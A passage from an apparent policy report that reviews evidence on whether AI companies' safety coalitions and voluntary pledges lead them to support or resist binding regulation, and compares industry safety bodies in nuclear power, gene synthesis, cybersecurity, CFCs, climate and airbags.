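Although companies endorse bills publicly, most of their conversations with officials are private. Researchers have tried to learn about those conversations by interviewing people who work on AI policy, and have looked for signs of influence in letters, consultation responses and the text of bills. None set out to measure the effect of a safety coalition, but several studied things that coalitions produce, such as tests, voluntary standards and technical advice.

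### What counts as capture

Much of this research looks for regulatory capture. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies obtain strict rules that keep out new competitors. David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By that definition, persuading legislators to pass no law can also be capture, but lobbying for a law that serves the public interest is not.

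*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes an even broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as any process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". This is too broad to be useful here because it doesn't distinguish a company that strengthens a law from one that weakens it.

The narrower definition also has a problem, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, and the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

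### What policy experts told interviewers

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, to academics, and to people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with people working on policy in the EU or the UK. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a general-purpose AI developer at the time. They showed each expert a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

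The experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, in 15 interviews. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. Only four experts thought donations were already important, but the large political committees described in the previous section did not yet exist.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that protect large companies. Only three interviews touched on the use of rules to hold back competitors, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, but that is no longer a good reason for doubt. *A Framework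 for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also casts doubt on the classic account that companies use rules to hold back competitors, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

The experts disagreed about why a company would support regulation. One thought that some companies sincerely wanted to protect the public. Another agreed but warned that more self-interested companies could co-opt the sincere companies' positions. A third said that a large company might back a rule when a competitor was doing something unpopular. The former congressional staffer thought that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law, so that they could avoid new costs while competitors had to catch up. Theory predicts the same motive for a coalition member losing business to outsiders, but the staffer's view was an untested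 opinion.

One researcher told Wei and colleagues that industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. If that is right, a standard that every member of a safety coalition accepts could sway officials more than any one member's lobbying. Another expert said that voluntary commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Such commitments can help bring about a law as well as help prevent one. California later required developers to publish the kind of safety frameworks that several companies had first adopted voluntarily.

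Wei and colleagues also report, citing press coverage, that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. This makes endorsements seriously unreliable as evidence of a company's position. A company that publicly endorses a bill but privately asks for its main clause to be removed would look like a supporter in most of the available evidence.

The interviews can't show how much any of these channels matters. The counts record how many experts considered a channel important after the interviewer showed them a list. The sample was small and not random. The researchers also deliberately left out ways in which industry influence might benefit the public, so they could not have found that collaboration improved a law.

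Accounts from inside companies are rarer. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations test generative AI for dangerous behaviour, includes one from a participant who said their company put shareholders first because regulators were unlikely to single it out. The participant said the company would avoid being the least compliant on AI safety but would aim to be "the second least". One anonymous remark is weak evidence about the industry, but a company that thought this way would have strong reason to oppose stricter enforcement.

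### Safety work as an argument against law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety techniques to steer governments towards voluntary standards. They analysed company letters, policies and consultation responses, drawing on the law professor Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between two ways a company can reduce a law's burden. It can design its technology to fall outside the law, or it can try to change the law, by which Wu meant lobbying. Yew and Judge think that publishing safety tests can have the same effect as lobbying.

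Their main example is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Companies promise to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. These promises are useful only if the tests are reliable, so companies describe the tests as rigorous science. When legislators propose to make testing compulsory, companies reply that the science is too young. Anthropic told California in 2024 that this "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. More research then makes the tests look more credible, which strengthens the case for relying on the promises.

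Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI collaborated to help fund the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers who study how to evaluate frontier models. Yew and Judge suggest that such funding makes voluntary testing look more legitimate and encourages governments to prioritize further research. The AI Now Institute sees a similar pattern in 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a government institute test their models while much of the industry fought SB 1047.

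The two parts of the companies' argument are less contradictory than they sound, because a test can be reliable enough for a developer to use as a warning about its own model but too unreliable to use in deciding whether the developer has broken the law. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests fail to protect anyone. Their examples show that companies have used safety work to argue against binding rules, but not whether this persuaded any legislator. The examples also can't show how often companies have done this, because Yew and Judge had no rule for selecting documents.

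The theory does not easily explain the same companies' later positions. By June 2026 Anthropic wanted a federal agency to test models before release, and OpenAI had endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois. If the immaturity of the science had been only an excuse, the companies could have kept using it, since experts still disagree about how to test models. A defender of the theory could answer that the argument had already achieved its purpose by 2026, because SB 1047 had failed and the laws that followed were milder.

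Companies can also resist regulation without mentioning safety research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies present rules as a handicap in a race with China. In 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Some experts in the 2024 interviews had also heard this argument about China from companies. A company can make the argument without a coalition, so even if a safety coalition made its members more willing to accept rules, fear of China could cancel the effect.

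### Who supplies evidence to regulators

Regulators depend on outsiders for information, and companies could exploit this by overwhelming them with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in public comments to US federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, then dropped short submissions and near-duplicates, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and measured its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

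Businesses cited less evidence than any other type of organisation. In comments of equal length, civil society groups and universities each cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Trade associations and coalitions, which would probably include bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses did. Most of the extra citations were to laws and government documents, and these groups cited research no more often than businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal case.

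About half of the business comments cited the organisation's own work, but other groups cited their own just as often. Among the 779 organisations in this part of the analysis, 38 accounted for 55% of all such citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in public comments. They are much weaker evidence about frontier developers, because the business category includes every kind of company, and a developer's detailed technical report would count as a website if it were published only on the developer's own site. Companies may also save their best information for private meetings. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the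 proposals had not led to one. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### How well companies kept their 2023 pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far all 16 had kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

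The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero and none met all three criteria, so the average could not have exceeded 21%. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, so the abstract's figure must be closer. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

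The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. About 3 of the 34 percentage points between the groups come from one of the 30 questions, which asked whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks. Companies earned that point largely by belonging to the Forum.

Selection could explain most of the remaining gap, given the Forum's admission conditions. Several companies outside the Forum, such as Apple and Salesforce, also had less reason to keep some of their commitments. Amazon and Meta scored 67% after about seven months of membership, and nobody scored them before they joined. Wang and colleagues note that the Forum publishes guidance meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so membership may have helped. But we can't tell from the scores whether companies that kept their commitments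 wanted a law or used their record to argue against one.

Low scores do not prove that companies broke their promises, because only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. But the lack of public information is an argument against letting pledges replace law. A legislator deciding whether a law is still necessary needs to know whether companies are keeping their promises, and for almost half of the questions nobody outside the companies could tell.

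A binding rule could at least require companies to report what they have done and penalise them if they don't, but it would not automatically work better. The two researchers disagreed partly because the commitments were vague, and a court would struggle just as much with a statute that required companies to "empower" their safety teams. The study also has no comparison group of companies under a legal duty, so it can't show how much more companies would have done if the law had required it.

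Companies have kept later pledges no better. CSIS cites a tracker of the safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, which gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. Pledges do sometimes influence decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted organisations because the model could find security flaws, which was consistent with its Seoul commitments. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have decided differently.

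According to the text of the White House commitments, the companies intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Citing such pledges as a reason not to legislate therefore treats them as a permanent replacement for law, which the companies did not offer.

### Why modest bills passed

CSIS compared nine frameworks for regulating frontier AI up to June 2026: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. Under all nine, developers are expected to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce risks. Leading companies were already doing much of this. The state bills that became law stayed close to these practices, while the most demanding proposals failed or lost their strictest clauses.

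| Clause | Where it appeared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | The governor vetoed the bill, and later state bills left the clause out |
| Duties on companies that rent out computing power | SB 1047 | Later state bills left it out |
| Ban on releasing high-risk models | Early version of the RAISE Act | New York dropped it |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Early version of the RAISE Act | New York dropped it, but California kept it in SB 53 |
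| Independent audits | Versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Both states dropped it, but Illinois kept it in SB 315 |

One reading is that collaboration on shared practices helped produce binding rules that might not otherwise exist. On this reading, legislators could copy duties that companies had already shown to be practical, and companies had little reason to fight rules they were already following. CSIS calls this "coevolution" and stresses that many of the same people took part in several of these efforts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group that worked on the EU Code.

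Industry practice may instead have limited what the law could demand. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which the final version of SB 53 became a benchmark and the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. The resulting rules mostly require disclosure. A company must publish its safety framework, but nothing in the California or New York laws stops it from releasing a model that the framework should have ruled out.

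The evidence for either reading is thin. Of the six state bills, three had become law, two were pending and only SB 1047 had failed. Governor Newsom said he objected to it partly because it applied only to the most expensive models and could give people a false sense of security. CSIS did not compare states where companies had shared their practices with states where they had not, because every legislature could read the same frameworks.

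Illinois is the strongest evidence against a fixed cap, because the state kept the audit requirement in its bill despite TechNet's objection. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the bill, so the cap may have risen to what two leading developers would accept. A law imposing a duty that all the leading developers opposed would be much stronger evidence that industry practice does not limit legislation.

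### Telling expertise from capture

The best defence of AI companies' influence on policy is that legislators need the companies' knowledge. Developers have unpublished test results, incident records and experience of which safeguards fail. Without that knowledge, a legislature might require a test that does not work or overlook a danger it does not know about. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is desirable for this reason. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that industry's role in writing European standards could dilute the rules, but it also finds that governments struggle to pay for the expertise that enforcement would require.

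The defence is strongest for facts that only a developer has, and weaker for judgements about how strict a law should be, where a company has the most at stake and its expertise matters less. In practice, companies offer both together. The former congressional staffer in the 2024 interviews recalled a cryptocurrency exchange that sent former senior officials to a hearing, where they mixed useful information about cybercrime with points that suited the company. The staffer also said that companies prefer to argue about technical details because officials can rarely match them there.

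Researchers could distinguish expertise from capture more reliably by tracing individual requests. They could list the changes that companies, universities and charities asked for in a bill, record which ones legislators made, and ask independent engineers to judge each change without knowing who had proposed it. If the engineers thought the companies' successful requests made the bill work better, expertise would be the more likely explanation. If those requests mainly reduced the companies' obligations and the engineers saw no technical reason for them, capture would be more likely.

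Some of the industry's claims are also predictions that researchers can check. TechNet, for example, warned that audits in Illinois would be highly subjective. Before the audits begin, researchers could give two auditors the same developer's records and see how often they agree. Wide disagreement would show that TechNet's warning gave legislators information they needed, while close agreement would suggest that it was mainly a reason to avoid audits.

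The citation data that Tran and colleagues collected could help test directly whether coalitions lead companies to lobby for binding rules. A researcher could find every comment that cites the Frontier Model Forum's publications and record whether the commenter uses them to support a binding duty, propose a different one or argue for waiting. Comparing members' comments from before and after a publication would also show whether the shared research changed what they asked for or only gave them something new to cite.

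## Case histories of safety bodies in other industries

The AI coalitions are about three years old, so their outcomes are not yet known. Competitors in other industries have shared safety work for decades, long enough for legislators to pass a law or give up on one. This section compares four of these histories by what the companies shared, who stayed outside, how credible the threat of legislation was, what members asked for, and what law, if any, followed.

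### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Leaders of the US nuclear industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) less than six months later (Wallace, 2011, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*). INPO evaluates plants, trains staff, analyses accidents and near misses, and helps struggling plants. Its evaluation teams include experienced staff from other utilities. INPO does not make its grades public, but it shares them with the utilities' chief executives at a yearly meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing.

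Every US utility with a nuclear plant joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly for financial reasons. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators have to help pay for an accident that exceeds one operator's insurance. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this made the plants each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The other reason was that utilities feared the public reaction to a second accident anywhere, which could have closed plants everywhere. The standard history, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this shared risk.

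The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed every plant and could shut any of them down when the industry founded INPO, so INPO's members never had to choose between a private body and a public one. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC expanded its limited resident inspector scheme to all commercial plants and made it permanent.

Members did not use INPO to ask for more laws. Wallace describes it as "not an advocate", and the utilities lobbied through trade associations, much as the Frontier Model Forum's members lobby separately from the Forum. Some in the industry wanted to limit the regulator's involvement. The American Nuclear Society's *Looking back at coverage of TMI* revisits an article in which Clark, an industry author, warned the NRC against trying to manage the utilities' business.

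INPO's work clearly delayed a binding rule on one subject, the training of plant staff. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on this training. INPO was already accrediting training programmes, and in 1985 the NRC published a policy statement that relied on this accreditation instead of writing a rule. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court decided that Congress had required something binding. The NRC adopted a rule in 1993, eight years after the policy statement. Much of the rule's content came from INPO's programme, and INPO accreditation remained an accepted way to comply.

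There is better evidence that INPO made plants safer. Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews to describe appalling practices before the accident and INPO's part in changing them. But INPO needed the NRC's help. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut. INPO's criticism helped to force out the utility's top executives only after that order.

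The NRC had critics too. The watchdog group POGO reported in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* that the commission had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. If both accounts are right, an industry can improve its own practice while its regulator is lax, so a coalition's safety record is weak evidence of its effect on law.

No AI coalition has a regulator that can close a member's operations, or an insurance market that makes membership nearly compulsory. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start without either.

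### Gene synthesis

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. Most customers are ordinary researchers, but a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus, so careful companies check the sequence and the customer before shipping. Of the four industries, this one most resembles frontier AI. The check costs money, sometimes loses the company a sale, and mainly protects third parties.

Some DNA synthesis companies wanted regulation before they had a lasting coalition. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and defined the virus so broadly that manufacturers feared committing the crime by accident. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name, for delivery to a house in London, and showed how little checking some companies did. Seven companies formed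 a consortium that summer. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), its founders meant to lobby for sensible rules to be in place before anything bad happened. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

A dispute in 2009 led to a lasting standard for screening gene synthesis orders. A group founded by German companies had drafted a code under which a human expert would examine suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method, an automatic check against a prepared list. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and the two withdrew their proposal within months. In November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required human review. The founders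 had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to the IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

Binding rules were unlikely by then. A federal advisory board had recommended in 2006 that the government mandate common screening standards, but a working group of federal agencies preferred voluntary guidance. The group published a draft eight days after the IGSC's launch and a final version in 2010. Some people in the industry thought the guidance set a lower standard than companies already met. A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most companies were complying.

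The IGSC doesn't seem to have been why officials chose the voluntary route, although the sequence looks like forestalling. Companies screened, officials could see them screening, and no federal duty followed for more than a decade. But officials had started work in 2007, two years before the IGSC existed. They said they wanted rules they could update as the science changed, and they didn't want to build a new regulator. The consortium may have made the voluntary route easier to defend.

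#### Why members came to want a law

DNA became cheaper but the experts who review flagged orders did not, so the cost of careful screening grew relative to the price of the product. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* concluded that voluntary screening put companies at a commercial disadvantage that grew as prices fell. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) report in *Competitive Compliance* that experts estimate a fifth of orders still go unscreened. They also heard from researchers that US biotechnology companies were sending more of their bulk orders to cheap suppliers in China. Some Chinese companies belong to the IGSC, but only one had declared that it followed the US government's screening framework.

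Gammack, the chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays orders and sometimes means turning away business. He adds that a provider that skips screening may win the order. He asks for audits and real consequences, which would apply to his own company. Ansa is in much the same position as the members who wanted a law in the earlier worked example.

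A law might also save members money. Nearly all the manufacturers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest cost of screening was not knowing how much was enough. A company unsure of the standard may spend more than its competitors do, and its customers can't predict which orders it will question.

In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill, S. 3741, to make every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States screen its orders and customers. According to the Office of Senator Cotton, its supporters include Twist Bioscience, Ginkgo Bioworks and Integrated DNA Technologies, one of the IGSC's five founders. In June the chair of the IGSC's board, who works for Twist, signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The heads of Twist and Ansa and the chief technology officer of ATUM, formerly DNA2.0, also signed.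 Endorsing S. 3741 is the third step on the scale of support described earlier. The IGSC itself has been less specific, although Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, says the consortium has long called for policies that level the playing field.

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and senior AI executives at Meta and Microsoft also signed the letter, published in Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders from five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members thus jointly asked for a binding rule on another industry. Their own companies would bear little of the cost and would benefit, because a DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order may stop an attack that an AI model had helped to plan.

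#### How much the consortium had to do with it

Members' views changed over the IGSC's lifetime, but so did the views of people outside it. In 2010 Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the voluntary guidance and argued against stricter oversight. In 2021 she testified in favour of a Maryland bill that would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day. She had no DNA sales to protect, so whatever changed her mind, such as cheaper DNA or new methods of building viruses, could have changed the companies' minds too. The founders of the 2006 consortium had wanted regulation from the start, which suggests that companies already in favour of regulation were the ones that chose to form such groups.

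There is firmer evidence that the IGSC shaped the content of rules. A 2022 California law directed state universities to consider the consortium's criteria when buying DNA, and the June letter suggested that states build on existing industry guidelines. A law that copies a private standard will have the same gaps. In a 2024 test, 36 of 38 companies agreed to supply DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC. The consortium called the test misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from people affiliated with prominent laboratories at MIT.

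Large companies could gain from a screening mandate if it raised their rivals' costs. Hovde and colleagues think this unlikely, since free screening software exists and small manufacturers mostly compete on difficult, expensive sequences, for which screening is a minor cost. However, they were arguing for a mandate and relied heavily on interviews. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also support binding rules but take this risk more seriously because larger companies can comply more easily. They recommend clear public standards and more independent screening services, so that small manufacturers don't have to build their own systems.

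The companies still don't have the law they asked for. The Biden administration required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened, but the Trump administration rescinded that framework in May 2025. Its replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. Suppliers to federally funded researchers will have to use screening systems that a government agency has verified, and buyers who break the rules can lose funding for up to five years. But Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that private laboratories can still buy from anyone, so the outsiders keep part of their market. Neither S. 3741 nor a similar House bill had passed when the policy came out. The European Union may mandate screening first, under a proposal with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue.

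### Cybersecurity

In the late 1990s, American banks, electricity companies and other operators of critical infrastructure began setting up centres to share warnings about cyberattacks. Like the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, these centres took little business away from their members.

The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 originally provided for information sharing and would have required operators of power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure to meet minimum security standards drafted with industry's help. Los Angeles Times' *Cyber-security measure fails to pass in Senate* (2012) reported that many operators had not improved their security on their own, arguing that the threats were speculative. The US Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed the standards. It had spent $66.4 million on lobbying the year before, according to Bangor Daily News' *U.S. Chamber of Commerce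 leads defeat of Collins-Lieberman cyber security bill* (2012).

The sponsors then made the standards voluntary and offered companies incentives to meet them. A supporter of the bill complained in the Congressional Record (2012) that this was still not enough for the Chamber. The Chamber argued that the bill could impede cybersecurity, according to Dark Reading. In August the bill fell eight votes short of the 60 it needed to proceed, Power Magazine reported, and a second attempt in November fell nine short.

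Businesses were divided over the bill. Security Magazine's *U.S. Senate Kills Cybersecurity Act of 2012* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members sell technology, was disappointed that the bill failed. Some opposition came from privacy groups, which were worried about government eavesdropping rather than the cost of security, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Security Bill Dead After Second U.S. Senate Rebuff* (2012).

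The House had already passed a bill that covered only the sharing of information about cyber threats. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Cybersecurity Legislation Vote* criticised it for "doing nothing to protect the nation's critical infrastructure". President Obama issued an executive order in February 2013, which led to a set of voluntary standards. In December 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act with the support of the US Chamber of Commerce. The act protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats, and exempts that sharing from antitrust law. It doesn't require them to share information or secure their systems.

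The outcome fits the idea that companies will accept help with sharing information but refuse duties. The stronger claim, that sharing took the place of duties, is harder to support, because a bill containing both had failed three years before the sharing law passed. A trade association, not the centres, led the opposition, on behalf of many companies that had little to do with infrastructure. Passing a sharing law may still have let legislators say they had acted, but showing this would require evidence from the legislators themselves.

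Companies' duties came later, after a serious attack. In May 2021 criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the US East Coast's fuel, to shut down for several days. The government soon imposed security requirements on pipeline operators, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents. The 2015 act did not prevent either step, but it had already given companies an antitrust exemption without requiring anything in return, so legislators could no longer offer that exemption in exchange for security standards. Congress would also have to choose whether to require something in return for an exemption for AI safety work.

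### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Producers jointly paid for atmospheric research and disputed the case for regulation. The United States still banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, companies that made or used the chemicals formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the limits. It was a lobbying body from the start, unlike INPO or the IGSC. The threat of regulation faded after Ronald Reagan became president, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, largely stopped looking for substitutes, as the theory of forestalling predicts.

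The threat returned in the mid-1980s. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and a lawsuit by an environmental group forced the agency to reconsider its limits. In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would support an international limit on the growth of CFC production. DuPont soon went a little further and called for a limit on worldwide emissions.

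Commercial interests help explain the change. The spray-can ban had hurt American producers while their European competitors went on selling, and another US-only law would have done the same, whereas a treaty would bind foreign producers too. DuPont also knew of possible substitutes, but they would cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would pay that while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed a rule to create the market. It could afford to lose its CFC sales, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

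Some Europeans suspected that DuPont already had substitutes ready and wanted the treaty in order to take their customers. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later described this suspicion and thought it mistaken. DuPont's behaviour over the next two years does not look planned. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve CFC use by the end of the century, much more than the Alliance had asked for. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well, and by the end of the month DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs altogether. Governments agreed on a full phase-out in 1990.

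In this industry, the treaty led competitors to collaborate on safety testing. Once they all had to replace the same chemicals by the same dates, producers from several countries set up a joint programme to test whether the substitutes were toxic.

An AI developer would be in DuPont's position if it had a reliable but expensive way to make models safe, and customers would not pay for it unless every developer had to use it. No developer has such a method yet. But like DuPont, American developers do complain about rules that would bind them but not their foreign competitors, and no AI treaty restricts those competitors as the Montreal Protocol restricted DuPont's.

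### A climate coalition and the airbag

The US Climate Action Partnership brought together ten companies, including DuPont, General Electric and BP's American arm, and four environmental organisations. At its launch in January 2007, it asked Congress for a binding cap on greenhouse gas emissions, with permits that companies could trade. Its detailed 2009 plan called for an 80% cut by 2050 and for the government to give away many of the permits at first, which would have spared members much of the early cost. The House passed a similar bill by 219 votes to 212, but the bill lapsed without a Senate vote, and by then BP, Caterpillar and ConocoPhillips had left the partnership.

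This partnership went further towards binding law than any AI coalition has, reaching the third step of the scale and arguably the fourth. It shows that competitors can lobby together for a strict rule, alongside critics of their industry. But the companies joined it to ask for a cap, so it can't show that working together on safety made them want one.

Insurers wanted airbags in cars because they paid for injuries, while carmakers paid for the airbags. Trout notes that insurers had been testing how cars withstood crashes long before the federal road safety agency did. When the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, the insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not justified its decision. Congress made airbags compulsory in 1991, and the requirement took full effect later in the decade.

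Lower risks also allow an insurer to offer cheaper policies and win customers, Trout adds. The insurers' research gave them evidence for a rule that applied to another industry, so they had little reason not to lobby for it. This suggests that an AI safety coalition might produce more lobbying for binding rules if it shared its test results with insurers and large business customers instead of keeping them among developers. Those groups would bear some of the losses from an unsafe model without bearing the direct cost of testing it.

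### The cases compared

| Case | What companies shared | Outsiders | Threat of law | What members asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Inspections, training, accident analysis | None | Regulator already in place | No new law through INPO | More inspection; binding training rule after a lawsuit |
| Gene synthesis | Screening standard | About a fifth of orders unscreened | Weak until the 2020s | Mandatory screening | Rule for federally funded buyers; wider bills pending |
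| Cybersecurity | Warnings about attacks | Many operators | Serious in 2012 | Legal protection for sharing; most opposed duties | Sharing law in 2015; some duties from 2021 |
| CFCs | Atmospheric research, later toxicity tests | Foreign producers, until the treaty | Strong in 1980 and from 1985 | Limit on growth, then on emissions | Treaty, then full phase-out |
| Climate partnership | Policy proposals | Most large emitters | Growing | Binding cap with free permits | House bill that died in the Senate |
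| Airbags | Crash research by insurers | Carmakers bore the cost | Rule already proposed | Airbag mandate | Mandate in 1991 |

Companies asked for binding rules on their own industry when competitors could undercut them and a law might reach those competitors. This was true of DNA manufacturers and CFC producers. Nuclear utilities had no competitors outside the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and they did not ask for binding rules. Companies shared safety information both in industries that sought such rules and in industries that fought them, so sharing alone did not distinguish the two groups.

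Six cases can't establish a rule, and the way they came to be known makes them even less reliable. People write books about INPO and the ozone treaty because they succeeded. A coalition that kept a law off the agenda leaves no bill or vote to study, and often nobody writes its history. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 industries have had safety coalitions and that in 5 of them, members asked for a law. If historians wrote up 4 of those 5 and only 2 of the other 45, members would have sought a law in two-thirds of the recorded cases, when the true rate was one in ten.

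Choosing cases because no law followed would mislead in the opposite direction. A safer method is to list an industry's coalitions, or the companies that could have joined one, before looking at what they lobbied for. Researchers can do this in the chemical industry, where they can compare hundreds of members and non-members of the Responsible Care programme.

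## Statistical studies of firms that join voluntary programmes

The main trade association of US chemical companies launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices for pollution, plant safety, transport and emergencies. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, both runs the programme and lobbies for the industry. AI companies divide these jobs between the Frontier Model Forum and their trade associations.

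The codes specified which procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. For example, the pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

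### Pollution and accidents

US manufacturers must report their toxic releases to a public inventory. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used this inventory to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to the programme each year. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with the releases expected from a plant of its size making similar products.

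Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than similar companies. After the programme began in 1989, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members.

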